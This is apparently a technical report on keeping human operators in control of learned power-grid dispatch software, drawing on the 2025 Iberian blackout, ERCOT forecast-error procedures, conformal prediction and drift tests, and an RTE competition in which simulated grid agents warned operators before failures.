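On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power in the first European blackout caused by excessive voltage. The case involves conventional equipment that people switched by hand, not machine learning, but it is useful here because the official reports record when operators acted and how fast conditions changed.

Power plants disconnect themselves to avoid damage when the voltage gets too high. Voltage depends partly on reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing useful work. Absorbing reactive power lowers the voltage. Generators can automatically adjust how much they absorb. Shunt reactors, which are large coils connected to the grid, also absorb it, but Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica, switched them on and off manually.

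The Spanish government's *Informe no confidencial Comité de análisis 28A* (2025) lists the switching minute by minute. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission system operators, covers the later losses of generation.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:04–12:05 | Voltage falls during an oscillation; operators disconnect four reactors |
| 12:17–12:24 | Voltage falls again; operators disconnect four more |
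| 12:22 | The second oscillation ends and voltage starts to rise |
| 12:26–12:28 | Operators connect five reactors |
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to rise quickly across the grid |
| 12:32:57 | Plants near Granada producing 355 MW disconnect |
| 12:33:16–12:33:18 | Plants producing a further 1,655 MW disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The Spanish system collapses |

Operators manually connected the first reactor about four minutes after the voltage began to rise, and the fifth after about six minutes. The voltage rose more slowly after 12:22, and ENTSO-E credits these connections with helping to stabilise it until 12:32.

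The rapid voltage rise left operators far less time. At the Olmedilla substation, the voltage rose from 413 to 428 kilovolts in 57 seconds before the first large group of plants disconnected. Each loss removed equipment that had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more plants disconnected. Connecting a single reactor at the pace operators had managed a few minutes earlier would have taken about four times as long as they had. Spain had about 58% of its reactor capacity connected at 12:32, and ENTSO-E concluded that operators could not have connected the rest in time.

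The government's list also includes a possible example of manual control lagging behind the grid. Operators disconnected a reactor at Morata at 12:24, two minutes after the voltage started to rise, and reconnected it at 12:28. Local conditions may explain this, but it is also consistent with operators acting on a situation that had already changed.

Accounts differ on whether the operators could have had an earlier cue. Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025) describes a continued upward trend in voltage by 12:30, while the government describes a downward one. The power systems researcher Bialek (2026) thinks the rise was not unexpected. The operators had about ten minutes, enough to connect more reactors, if a clear cue existed soon after 12:22, but less than one minute if it came only at 12:32. The voltage was still within Spain's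 legal limits at 12:30, so the limits did not yet require anyone to act. According to pv magazine, operators also had no live display of the gap between the reactive power that generators were supposed to absorb or supply and what they delivered, which made part of the problem hard to detect.

Starting another power plant in time was even less realistic. Red Eléctrica asked for a gas plant in Andalusia to help control the voltage, but the plant needed an hour and a half to start and was due at 14:00. To have it running at 12:32, operators would have had to order it by 11:02. Red Eléctrica found nothing significant before noon, though it describes one incident as a possible prelude, in which two railway transformers disconnected after a steep rise in voltage. That rise began at 11:04, two minutes after the plant would have had to be ordered.

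The operators' earlier interventions had side effects too. To dampen the oscillations, they connected extra lines and reduced exports to France and Portugal. Both measures worked, but they left the lines more lightly loaded, which raises the voltage. Takeover plans should therefore cover how an intervention affects the rest of the grid, especially when different desks handle different problems.

Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a summary of the full ENTSO-E report, describes simulations showing that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. But operators could not have left every reactor connected all morning, because the oscillations had pulled the voltage as low as 375 kilovolts and reactors would have lowered it further. Equipment that reacts within seconds avoids this dilemma. The expert panel recommended automatic control of shunt reactors, and wants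 generators to adjust to the voltage automatically wherever possible.

Red Eléctrica emphasizes the generators' role more. It argues that reactors cannot provide dynamic voltage control, and that the conventional power plants obliged to provide it responded inadequately. Red Eléctrica is responsible for the reactors, so it has an interest in this argument, but ENTSO-E also found that some conventional generators had not met their requirements. Most renewable plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, so they absorbed less when their output dropped, regardless of the voltage.

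Automation also has to suit the hazard. Spain and Portugal had automatic schemes that disconnect customers in an emergency, and these worked as designed. But their designers were mainly planning for a shortage of generation and a falling frequency, and the schemes could not stop a cascade that began with high voltage. Bialek adds that some transformers adjust voltage only after a deliberate delay, to avoid unnecessary operations. A company that automates a task because people are too slow still has to check that the automation is fast enough and designed for the hazard.

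### Approving every recommendation

An operator who approves an algorithm's recommendations can run out of time even when nothing has gone wrong. Suppose a learned dispatch system proposes 20 changes in each five-minute cycle and a careful check takes 30 seconds. The operator can check only 10 per cycle, so the backlog grows by 10 each time and reaches 120 after an hour. Most of those proposals are useless by then because they rest on old data.

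Ten recommendations per cycle would still be too many because they would leave the operator no time for alarms, telephone calls or checking results. If approvals are limited to one minute of each cycle, the operator can handle two recommendations.

There are several ways to make the numbers fit, each with a drawback:

- The operator can check faster. At 15 seconds each, the 20 recommendations just fill the cycle, but the checks probably catch fewer errors.
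- A second operator doubles the capacity, but the two have to coordinate, because changes at neighbouring plants affect the same lines.
- The software can present all 20 changes as one plan. The operator can then judge its total cost and the resulting line flows, but may well miss one wrong base point.
- The company can require approval only for large or unusual changes. The software then decides what counts as unusual, and it may be wrong about exactly the cases that matter.

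The last option usually seems the most sensible to me in principle, but only with fixed limits that the learned system cannot change.

### Prior approval, veto and later audit

Approval in advance is only one way to involve a person. With a veto, the action goes ahead after a waiting period unless the operator stops it. With an audit, the software acts immediately and people review its decisions afterwards.

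| | Prior approval | Veto | Later audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the operator does nothing | The action does not happen | The action goes ahead | The action has already happened |
| Time needed | A check of every action before it takes effect | A check within the waiting period | A check of a sample, without time pressure |
| Main weakness | Necessary actions may come too late | Wrong actions go ahead if nobody notices | No protection against the first error |
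| Best suited to | Rare decisions that are hard to reverse | Frequent decisions that are easy to reverse | Small, very fast decisions |

The choice between prior approval and a veto matters most when the operator is distracted. If an alarm occupies the operator for three minutes, prior approval holds back every recommendation during that time, including the ones the grid needs, whereas a veto lets them all through, even the wrong ones. Doing nothing can also overload a power grid, so prior approval can be less cautious than it often looks.

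A veto is useful only if the waiting period gives the operator enough time to use it. In the line example, the operator needs 12 minutes to notice and understand a problem and decide what to do, so a 60-second waiting period would leave hardly any chance to object. Simple errors, such as an instruction to a plant that is out of service, are easier to catch.

Operators can have more time to intervene when a command changes a plant's output gradually than when it opens a circuit breaker, which takes effect almost immediately. With ERCOT's four-minute ramp, a plant has made only about a quarter of the change if an operator corrects a wrong base point after one minute.

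A control room can combine all three. It could require prior approval for disconnecting customers or starting a plant that must then run for hours, allow a veto over ordinary changes in output, and audit the signals that regulate frequency. This division is based on how much time people have to act and how easily they can reverse each action. A company should test it with its own operators. Leyli-abadi and colleagues likewise conclude that no single division of tasks between people and AI fits every situation.

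### GridOptions

GridOptions, the decision-support tool in TenneT's control room, keeps the approval workload low by working further ahead. It looks for ways to prevent overloaded lines over the next 24 hours, based on forecasts. Leyli-abadi and colleagues class it as AI, although the method they describe is a form of optimisation. The tool searches for a varied set of plans that balance grid security against simplicity in different ways.

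Operators compare the software's plans, choose one and carry it out themselves. Comparing five plans at three minutes each takes 15 minutes. Operators have time for that when the overload is six hours away, but if a relay will disconnect the line in 15 minutes, they would have no time left to carry out the plan. Having to choose may also discourage operators from simply accepting the software's answer, though they can still choose badly if all the plans rest on the same wrong forecast.

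GridOptions does not yet quantify its uncertainty, and Leyli-abadi and colleagues list this among the improvements it needs. An operator can see that one plan is simpler than another, but not how likely either is to fail. The first version is also not integrated with the control room's other tools, and operators cannot enter their own plans to compare with the software's proposals.

Koster and colleagues propose a different way of working for each time frame. A day ahead, operators would compare several weather forecasts and look for a plan that works under more than one of them, without committing to it. Within the day, they would prepare a series of measures to apply as conditions change. The software would repeat its calculations with each new forecast and alert operators when a plan would no longer work, giving them time to replace it.

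After an unexpected outage, operators would begin with plans prepared for the loss of a single line or plant. They would then restrict the software to one region and give it less than five minutes to find a remedy. In the line example, telephoning the plants and waiting for them to respond already takes all 15 minutes, so even this short calculation would come too late unless operators had an earlier warning or a faster way to send instructions. Koster and colleagues describe their proposals, based on the two sessions at TenneT, as a first step.

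## Detecting when the algorithm's predictions are uncertain or inaccurate

An operator who needs 12 minutes' notice of an overload depends on software that can detect when a prediction has become unreliable. The software can use two signals. *Uncertainty* is an estimate, made before the outcome, of how far off the prediction might be, and *inaccuracy* is the error measured afterwards. At 14:00, the software can forecast that demand at 15:00 will probably lie between 48,800 and 51,800 MW, but nobody can measure the error until 15:00.

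A forecast may turn out almost exactly right even if its uncertainty range is wide, or miss by thousands of megawatts even if the range is narrow. A control room needs both an uncertainty estimate, which comes early but may be wrong, and a measured error, which is more dependable but often comes too late to prevent the first bad decision.

### Ranges from quantiles and ensembles

A quantile forecast gives a value that the outcome should stay below with a chosen probability. To produce one, engineers train a model with a lopsided penalty. For a probability *q*, the penalty is:

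- *q* × (actual − forecast) when the actual value is higher;
- (1 − *q*) × (forecast − actual) when it is lower.

With *q* = 0.95, a forecast 100 MW too low receives a penalty of 95 points, and one 100 MW too high receives a penalty of 5. The model therefore learns to forecast high enough that demand exceeds its forecast only about one time in twenty. A second model with *q* = 0.05 provides the lower end of the range, and together they should enclose 90% of outcomes. The range can widen on a gusty afternoon and narrow on a calm night. However, the 90% figure applies to the training data, and a model that fits those data too closely will give ranges that are too narrow on new days.

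An ensemble is a group of forecasts from different models, or from one model with slightly different weather inputs, and the spread among the forecasts is used to measure uncertainty. Butler, in *ERCOT Forecasting Large Load Behavior in Operations*, lists several ways to combine machine learning models, including bagging, which trains copies of a model on random samples of the data. These methods are meant to predict more accurately how large flexible customers will cut their consumption, and disagreement between the models is a by-product. ERCOT's unit commitment desk already uses disagreement between forecasts in a simple way. The operator calls the load forecasting group when the next day's demand forecasts differ widely and it is unclear which one is correct, according to ERCOT's *Power Operations Bulletin # 2003* (2025).

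The members of an ensemble can all make the same mistake. ERCOT's manual for the Reliability Risk Desk, which handles wind and solar forecasts, includes a chart from December 2015, when ice had stopped wind turbines and output was far below a series of hourly forecasts. Forecasts like these could agree closely and still be wrong, because none of them allowed for the ice. According to Mago's *Wind and Solar Forecasting Practices at ERCOT*, ERCOT became able to override its wind forecast by hand that same year, for weather the forecasting process does not capture. Forecast vendors have since used plants' outage reports to improve their icing forecasts.

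A much older method adds one fixed margin to every forecast. In summer 2006, ERCOT (2006) had its day-ahead operators raise the demand forecast by one standard deviation of its past error when checking whether they needed more plants. Engineers supplied the value, and operators entered it in a table by hand. If forecast errors follow a bell curve, demand stays below the raised forecast about 84% of the time. Demand forecast errors often have a longer tail, so the true figure could easily be lower.

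### Conformal prediction step by step

Conformal prediction also adds a margin based on past errors, but it does not assume a bell curve or any other shape. It works with any forecasting model, including a neural network whose inner workings nobody can inspect. The steps are:

1. Collect *n* past forecasts that the model made for periods outside its training data, and calculate the size of each error.
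2. Choose a tolerated miss rate *e*, for example 0.10.
3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest.
4. Calculate *k* = (*n* + 1)(1 − *e*), rounded up to a whole number.
5. Take the *k*-th smallest error as the margin, and add it to and subtract it from the new forecast.

Suppose there are 19 past errors and the three largest are 1,100, 1,400 and 2,300 MW. With *e* = 0.10, *k* is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the margin is the 18th smallest error, 1,400 MW. A forecast of 50,000 MW then becomes a range of 48,600 to 51,400 MW.

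The method guarantees that the true value falls inside the range with a probability of at least 1 − *e*. This is because a new error of the same kind as the 19 old ones is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. It stays within the margin if it takes one of the first 18 places, which has a probability of 18 in 20, or 90%.

This reasoning holds only if the errors are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order in which they could have occurred is equally likely. It also needs enough errors. With 19 errors, the lowest miss rate the method can support is 1 in 20, and a company that tolerates only one miss in a thousand needs at least 999 errors.

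The guarantee also applies only to the average over all hours. If 90% of hours are ordinary and the range covers 95% of them, it can cover as few as 45% of the difficult hours and still reach 90% overall. Such differences are realistic. Mago charts the average error of hour-ahead forecasts at ERCOT in two sets of difficult hours, those with drops of more than 2,000 MW and those classed as high-risk. The averages range from 517 to 1,824 MW. A single margin for all hours would be too wide on quiet days and too narrow during steep drops.

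A company can reduce this problem by keeping separate lists of errors for different conditions, such as calm hours and hours with steep ramps. Each list is then shorter, so it can't support a guarantee with as low a miss rate. The company can also start from a quantile forecast, measure how far past outcomes fell outside its range, and widen the range by a conformal margin. The widened range keeps the guarantee and still varies with the weather.

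The software can also keep the sign of each error, measured as actual minus forecast. In dispatch, demand above the forecast usually matters more than demand below it, because a shortage can force operators to disconnect customers. The software can sort the signed errors and calculate the upper and lower margins separately, allowing each half the tolerated miss rate. The range is then lopsided, for example from 1,200 MW below the forecast to 1,800 MW above it.

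### Why extreme weather breaks the guarantee

A 90% range calculated from past forecast errors can fail in extreme weather, because errors in those conditions are not exchangeable with errors from ordinary weeks. When turbines freeze, for example, a wind forecast fails for a reason that may have caused none of the past errors. If errors from mild months give a margin of 1,400 MW and the storm causes errors of 3,000 MW, actual output falls outside the range in every hour of the storm. The calculation does not detect this, and the screen still displays a 90% range.

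Consecutive errors also tend to be similar. A temperature forecast that is too low at noon is probably too low at one o'clock, so misses tend to cluster, which is worse for the grid than the same number spread over a month. A less obvious problem arises when engineers retrain and replace the forecasting model. The recorded errors came from the old model, so the company has to calculate the new model's errors before it can trust the margin.

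Adaptive versions drop the assumption of exchangeability and correct the range as outcomes arrive. In *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021), Gibbs and Candès adjust the miss rate that goes into the calculation after every forecast:

*new rate = old rate + step × (target rate − miss)*

Here *miss* is 1 if the true value fell outside the range and 0 if it fell inside. With a target of 0.10 and a step of 0.05, each miss lowers the rate by 0.045 and each hit raises it by 0.005. Nine hits cancel one miss, so the share of misses settles near one in ten over a long period, even if the weather or the grid changes.

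The table follows three misses in a row with a list of 100 past errors, which for simplicity stays the same throughout.

| Misses in a row | Rate used in the calculation | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 10th largest past error |
| 1 | 0.055 | 5th largest |
| 2 | 0.010 | Largest |
| 3 | Below zero | No finite margin |

After the third miss, the method can no longer give a reliable range. The designer should have the system warn the operator of this rather than hide the problem by capping the range at a maximum width.

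A simpler method keeps only the most recent errors, for example the last 100, but it reacts more slowly. The margin in the table is the 10th largest error, so it doesn't reflect the storm until ten storm errors have entered the list. With hourly forecasts that takes ten hours, compared with three for the adaptive method. A shorter list would react sooner but would contain too few errors to set a margin with a low miss rate.

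Both methods learn only from past misses. An error in a day-ahead forecast becomes known a day later, when a short storm may be over. Adaptive ranges are therefore most useful for forecasts a few minutes to an hour ahead. The guarantee also holds only over the long run, so a range could meet it despite being far too narrow for one day and slightly too wide for the next nine.

### Measuring errors as outcomes arrive

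The simplest measure of inaccuracy is the rolling error, which is the average forecast error over a recent period such as the last three hours. The software should calculate both the average size of the errors and their signed average, in which errors in opposite directions cancel. If a forecast alternates between 300 MW too high and 300 MW too low, the average size is 300 MW but the signed average is zero, and regulation reserve can absorb the swings. If the forecast is always 300 MW too low, the average size is the same, but the reserve is in constant use and may run out.

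ERCOT receives two wind forecasts and selects one for its software. If the other forecast has been more accurate, the operator considers switching to it when the selected one has been too high by more than 2,000 MW for at least three hours, or by more than 3,000 MW for at least one hour. The second threshold lets the operator respond sooner to a larger error. A constant overestimate of 1,900 MW meets neither threshold, but ERCOT also lets the operator act on any reliability concern.

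Forecast error is hard to measure because dispatch changes the outcome. If SCED orders a wind farm to produce less, its output falls below the forecast even when the forecast was correct. ERCOT therefore compares the forecast with the upper limit that wind farms report, which should stay at what they could have produced. If that limit falls when a farm is ordered to curtail, operators contact the company. Similarly, an accurate demand forecast looks too high after operators disconnect customers, so the software should exclude those hours or correct for them.

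A rolling average can overlook a small error that lasts. Drift tests add up the evidence instead. One common test, the cumulative sum, keeps a running score:

*score = previous score + error − allowance, but never less than zero*

Suppose the allowance is 200 MW, the alarm level is 1,000 MW, and a demand forecast starts to be 400 MW too low every hour. The score rises by 200 MW an hour and reaches the alarm level after five hours. A rule that reacts only to single errors above 1,000 MW would never trigger. A lower alarm level would detect the drift sooner but cause more false alarms from chance errors. Detecting forecasts that are too high requires a second score with the sign reversed.

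ERCOT's Resource Limit Calculator automatically tests very short forecasts. SCED uses a projection of how fast wind output is about to rise or fall. If actual output has moved in the opposite direction from the projection for more than 25 minutes, or five dispatch intervals, the calculator sets the projected change to zero, which treats wind output as constant. For solar power, the threshold is 35 minutes. When the projection matches the actual trend again, the software resumes using it. The test checks only direction, so a projection of a gentle drop passes even if the actual drop is ten times as steep.

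### Stale, missing and unfamiliar inputs

A forecast can be wrong because its inputs have stopped updating. This is easy to miss because a model that receives the same weather readings hour after hour still produces a smooth, plausible forecast. Its ensemble members will probably agree too if they all use the same outdated readings. The software should therefore check the age of each input before relying on any estimate of uncertainty.

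ERCOT's unit commitment desk informs the shift supervisor and the service desk when weather data are more than an hour old. If the wind forecast stops updating, the operator reports it and keeps in mind that the hourly commitment study may be skewed. Suspect telemetry can justify delaying the study until someone corrects the data. If a plant's telemetry fails, ERCOT says the company representing the plant may enter replacement values by hand. ERCOT can order the plant offline if the problem persists and threatens reliability. Values entered by hand can mislead automatic checks because they look normal but may not follow the plant's actual output.

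Fresh and correct inputs can still describe a situation unlike any in the model's training data. The easiest test is a range check, which flags a temperature higher or lower than any in that data. ERCOT's criteria for weather notices work similarly, although ERCOT wrote them to prepare people, not to test a model. In December 2025, ERCOT allowed a notice of extreme cold when forecast temperatures in two central zones of Texas were 25°F or lower, because such cold can affect demand and power plants abnormally. The threshold for extreme heat was 103°F, but only 94°F from October to May. A 95°F day is ordinary in August but unusual in April, when operators may have plants out for maintenance and households may use electricity differently.

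A range check on temperature alone cannot detect unusual combinations of inputs, but the Mahalanobis distance can. It measures how far the inputs are from the average of the training data, accounting for how they usually vary together. For example, if temperature and demand have a correlation of 0.9 in summer, an afternoon when both are two standard deviations above average has a distance of about 2. If temperature is two standard deviations above average and demand is two below, the distance is about 9, even though each value is just as unusual on its own. The cause could be a faulty meter or customers who have lost power, and in either case the forecast is worth checking.

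These tests don't measure how well the model handles an unfamiliar case. Butler writes that deep learning can predict accurately in *some* extreme weather, but doesn't specify which kinds. A model may also fail on familiar inputs when the relationship between those inputs and the outcome has changed. For example, as the total demand of the flexible customers Butler studies grows, so does the amount they cut, and a model trained on last year's cuts will underestimate this year's at the same temperature and hour. Butler's statistical model corrects for this by scaling its result to the customers' recent demand. In a model without that correction, the change would show up only in measured errors.

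### Checking the proposed action with a power-flow calculation

A learned dispatcher makes forecasts and also proposes actions, which an independent program can test before anyone carries them out. The program takes the current state of the grid, inserts the proposed base points and calculates the flow on every line. It then runs a contingency analysis and compares all the flows with the equipment's limits.

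Suppose a line carries 380 MW and has a limit of 400 MW. The dispatch algorithm proposes 100 MW more from a plant, and 30% of any extra output from that plant flows over the line. The new flow would be 410 MW, so a check against the limit rejects the proposal, whatever confidence the algorithm assigned to it. The check uses physics rather than past data, so it works just as well in weather that was absent from the algorithm's training data.

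ERCOT's closest practice to checking an algorithm's predictions is at its transmission desk, where operators verify and correct overloads that would follow the loss of a line or plant. That check applies to the state of the grid and to conventional software. ERCOT also asks the operator to ensure that each SCED solution is reasonable, but the procedure's steps mostly concern error messages, the timing of runs and telemetry. An experienced operator may well recognise an unreasonable set of base points, but a learned dispatcher might produce sound sets that look unusual or faulty sets that look normal.

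The check has to be independent in its data as well as its code. If both programs read the same faulty meter, they may agree on a wrong answer. A full check also has to calculate voltages, because simplified calculations that treat voltage as constant are fast but would not have detected the kind of danger that caused the Iberian blackout. The network calculation can also fail. If ERCOT's state estimator or contingency analysis stops solving, ERCOT gives operators and engineers up to 15 minutes from the last good solution to fix it before they notify others and arrange a substitute assessment. During that time, a learned dispatcher that depends on the check should not send new base points, or at least should not change them by much.

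A power-flow check also cannot correct a bad forecast. It may confirm that the proposed output is safe for 50,000 MW of demand when demand is about to reach 51,800 MW. One remedy is to run the check for the forecast and for each end of its range, and to accept the proposal only if all three runs pass. This covers only part of the uncertainty, because the same total demand can be distributed differently across the network.

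### Deriving the threshold from the consequences

A wide error range in a demand forecast is a problem only if the grid cannot cope with it. Suppose the software forecasts 50,000 MW of demand, with an error range of −1,200 to +1,800 MW, and plants have 1,500 MW of upward reserve. If demand reached the top of the range, the reserve would fall 300 MW short, so the system should warn the operator. With 2,000 MW of reserve, the same forecast would need no warning.

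A percentage threshold gives a worse result. The upper error is 3.6% of the forecast, so a rule that warns above 5% would give no warning while the grid was 300 MW short. The same rule would raise an alarm on a night with 30,000 MW of demand and an upper error of 1,600 MW, even though 4,000 MW of idle reserve could cover that error.

The comparison should count only reserve that can arrive in time. If plants can raise output by only 900 MW before the forecast hour, the shortfall in the example is 900 MW rather than 300 MW. Reserve behind a congested line doesn't count either. The company should also check the lower end of the range, since plants must be able to reduce output by 1,200 MW if demand is low. A 90% range still misses one case in ten, so the company has to choose the miss rate according to how bad a shortage would be.

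ERCOT makes a similar comparison several hours ahead. ERCOT has the Reliability Risk Desk estimate the *online room*, the generation left over after allowing for errors in the forecasts. In simplified form:

*online room = scheduled generation − possible loss of wind and solar − expected demand − possible extra demand*

Operators choose the two allowances themselves. They use smaller ones if the uncertainty is typical for the time of day and month, and larger ones if they expect volatile conditions. Their choice can determine whether the calculation shows a shortage. For example, if scheduled generation is 54,000 MW, expected demand is 50,000 MW and the allowance for extra demand is 1,800 MW, a wind and solar allowance of 2,000 MW leaves 200 MW to spare, but an allowance of 3,000 MW leaves a shortage of 800 MW.

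If the room is forecast to be negative in four to six hours, the operator contacts wind companies whose plans look wrong and considers overriding the wind or solar forecast or switching to another demand model. If a shortage is still forecast one to three hours ahead and imports cannot cover it, the operator first checks that the allowances are reasonable. Desk staff then discuss issuing a public notice of falling reserves or ordering more plants to start. The less drastic steps come first because the earlier warning is less certain.

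The size of the reserve is also based on past errors. Mago explains in *Usage of Probabilistic Wind and Solar Forecasts at ERCOT* that ERCOT sets its 10-minute and 30-minute reserves from errors in net-load forecasts made 30 minutes and 6 hours ahead, and adds to them to account for the growth of wind and solar power. ERCOT revises reserve quantities two days in advance for days that it expects to be especially hard to forecast. A range that exceeds the reserve therefore means that conditions are worse than the past conditions used to size the reserve, or that part of the reserve has already been used.

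### When the algorithm should abstain

Some decisions have no natural limit like a reserve. For these, a company can use Chow's rule, named after C. K. Chow, who studied machines for reading characters in the 1950s. The machine should decline to answer when the expected cost of its error is higher than the cost of passing the case to a person. With a probability of error *p*:

*abstain if p × cost of an error > cost of human handling*

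If a wrong dispatch plan costs $200,000 and handling by an operator costs $10,000, the software should abstain whenever *p*, the probability that its plan is wrong, is above 5%. If the operator would also be wrong 3% of the time, human handling costs another $6,000 on average and the threshold rises to 8%. These figures are invented, and a real company would find the cost of a rare blackout very hard to estimate.

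A fixed uncertainty threshold for handing decisions to an operator is only a starting point, because the operator's workload changes from minute to minute. An operator with little else to do can review a plan and lose little more than the time it takes. If the same operator is already dealing with a failed line, a second problem may delay both. When less time remains than a takeover needs, abstaining means that no instruction is sent, so the software needs an automatic fallback.

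A deeper weakness of the rule is that *p* comes from the model. Suppose the software proposes 1,000 plans and reports a 1% chance of error for each, but 60 turn out to be wrong. The rule passes none of the plans to the operator if the threshold is 5%, and all 1,000 if it is below 1%. No threshold can separate the 60 bad plans from the others, because the model reports the same confidence for all of them.

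If a company later finds that errors are six times as frequent as the model reported, it can correct the reported probability from 1% to 6%. The corrected figure is more accurate on average, but it does not show which plans are bad. To identify those, the control room needs evidence from outside the model, such as a second forecast or the power-flow check.

Conventional software can also fail while appearing to work. ERCOT warns its operators that when the Resource Limit Calculator fails, SCED produces invalid results even though its display shows it as available. Operators recognise the failure from the calculator's separate status line and flashing red alarm. A learned dispatcher should likewise have monitors that do not depend on its own report of how well it is working.

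### What ERCOT's operators do about forecast errors

ERCOT's basic procedure for weather and demand forecast errors dates from June 2021. ERCOT reviewed the whole Real-Time Desk manual in December 2025, and the change log up to September 2026 lists no later revision of these sections. Separate instructions for the wind and solar forecast desk took effect in December 2025. The procedure and the instructions all apply whether or not machine learning produced the forecast.

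| Forecast | What prompts action | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | It seems invalid | Notify the meteorologist |
| Demand | It needs adjusting, or has not updated for 75 minutes | Notify a forecast analyst or, for a missing update, software support |
| Short-term demand forecast for SCED | Its error is too high, or faulty telemetry has made it jump | Switch to another forecast |
| Wind | It has been too high by the amounts given above, and the other forecast was more accurate | Log the errors, inform the shift supervisor and consider switching |
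| Solar | It has been high enough to cause a reliability concern, and the other forecast was more accurate | The same as for wind |
| Wind during a storm | The expected error exceeds 20% of the affected capacity or 1,000 MW in a region, and several sources predict the storm | Ask an engineer to consider an override |

The third row matters most for dispatch, because this forecast helps determine the total that SCED divides among the plants. The software updates the forecast's contribution twice every ten minutes. By default, ERCOT uses a short-term forecast from an external supplier. If that forecast goes wrong, the operator checks the errors of ERCOT's internal short-term forecast and switches to it if they are reasonable. If the internal forecast is bad too, the operator ticks a box that makes the software use the mid-term forecast, then calls an analyst for immediate help.

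This is a quick takeover of one input, and SCED keeps running throughout. ERCOT defines how high an error is "too high" for wind but not for demand, so two operators could reasonably switch at different moments. The procedure also doesn't mention a predicted range. The operator reacts to errors that have already appeared and to data that have stopped arriving, while the Reliability Risk Desk is responsible for the allowances for uncertainty.

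ERCOT also tells operators not to switch back and forth between wind or solar forecasts for a small gain in accuracy, which it calls "chasing the forecast". The forecast that did better over the past hour may have done so by chance, and wind and solar companies have to update their plans to match whichever forecast is selected. Before returning to the normal demand forecast, the operator has to make sure someone has replaced the faulty telemetry with good data. Otherwise the short-term model will use the false values in later forecasts, and the error can come back after everyone believes it is fixed.

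## Warning the operator early enough and not too often

A warning about a doubtful prediction is useless if it arrives after the operator's last chance to act, and not much better if the nine warnings before it that day were false. Earlier warnings are less certain, so designers have to balance giving operators time to act against giving them too many false warnings. Most of the direct evidence comes from simulated power grids in which AI agents could ask for help before they failed.

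### RTE's competition on asking for help

*Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2021 competition with 100 participants, run by RTE and research partners in Ireland, the United States and the Netherlands. Each agent ran a simulated grid, about a third of a standard test network, in five-minute steps for a week at a time. It could reroute power by reconfiguring substations, which was cheap, or change the output of power plants, which was expensive. An "opponent" program disconnected one line about once a day, for two to eight hours. Lines that stayed overloaded for too long also disconnected, and the agent failed as soon as any customers lost power.

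An agent could also send a warning that named one of three areas of the grid. The operator was represented only by a number, the *attention budget*, which could not exceed 3, fell by 1 with each warning and recovered by 1.5 a day. An agent needed a budget of at least 1 to send a warning, so with a full budget it could send three in a row, but then had to wait 16 hours before the next one.

A warning counted only if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before a failure, and 35 minutes was ideal. Marot and colleagues reasoned that an operator cannot complete a study in the last 10 minutes, and that a warning more than an hour ahead is not selective enough. They give this formula for a valid warning:

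*score = 100 × (1 − |35 − minutes of notice| ÷ 25) × area factor*

The area factor was 1 if the warning named the right area and 0.67 if it named the wrong one. An agent that survived the whole week got 100 points, regardless of how many warnings it sent. An agent that failed without a valid warning lost 200 points. The warning score made up 30% of the total and operating costs the other 70%.

These rules leave out several things that matter in a control room. The only penalty for a false warning was the loss of part of the agent's budget. Every warning used the same amount of attention, whether an operator would need one minute or thirty to check it. No real operator took part, so the agent carried on alone after a warning and either survived or failed. The results can show how well the warnings predicted failure, but not whether a person could have prevented it.

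### How much notice the best agents gave

The two best agents, Xd_silly and SupremaciaChina, each survived 16 of the 24 weekly scenarios. Xd_silly, the winner, gave valid warnings in 5 of its 8 failures, and the runner-up did so in 4 of 8. The fifth-place agent had a negative warning score.

Marot and colleagues also report when each agent sent its best warning before each failure. Converted from five-minute steps into minutes, the notice was:

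| Scenario | Xd_silly (winner) | SupremaciaChina (runner-up) |
|---|---|---|
| December, first | 10 minutes, too late | 10 minutes, too late |
| December, second | 45 minutes | 40 minutes |
| January, first | 20 minutes | 75 minutes, too early |
| January, second | 35 minutes | 45 minutes |
| February | 10 minutes, too late | 15 minutes |
| March | Survived | 10 minutes, too late |
| June | 35 minutes | Survived |
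| November, first | 40 minutes | 10 minutes, too late |
| November, second | 10 minutes, too late | 20 minutes |

Both agents sent a warning before every failure, but six of the seven invalid warnings came only 10 minutes before the failure. Many of these failures followed soon after the opponent disconnected an important high-voltage line, so the agents had little sign of them before the disconnection.

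A valid warning could still have been too late for a real control room. In the earlier example of an overloaded line, a takeover takes 27 minutes from the alarm to the plants' response. The winner gave that much notice in four of its eight failures, and the runner-up in three, including the one in which its warning was too early for the competition's rules. A prepared plan and direct entry of instructions cut the takeover to 12 minutes, and every valid warning would have come early enough for that.

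The agents were much worse at identifying where the problem was. The published scores do not quite fit the formula above, but they fit exactly if the fraction is squared. If that was the formula used, only one of the nine valid warnings named the right area, while random guessing among three areas would average three. Nine cases are too few to conclude that the agents did worse than chance. However, awarding two-thirds of the points for naming the wrong area is probably too generous, because in a real control room such a warning could send the operator to study the wrong part of the grid.

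Most of the warnings were also not followed by a failure. The winner sent 0.63 warnings a day and the runner-up 0.78, or about 83 and 106 warnings over the roughly 130 simulated days that each agent kept the grid running. Only about one in 17 of the winner's warnings and one in 26 of the runner-up's were the valid warnings in the table. These ratios are rough, since an agent may have sent more than one valid warning before the same failure. Some of the other warnings may have been reasonable too, if the agent was in real danger and happened to survive.

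### The January scenario

An agent can waste its warnings, as SupremaciaChina did during one week in January. Early one evening, it sent its last warning 75 minutes before it failed, leaving no budget for another. It then made a long series of changes that took the grid far from its normal layout. Marot and colleagues write that the agent did not seem to know what it was doing or where it was going.

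Xd_silly got through the same evening with four actions. It had sent one warning early in the week, while the runner-up had sent two, and it still had some budget when it got into trouble. It failed only 95 minutes before the end of the week, after giving 20 minutes' notice.

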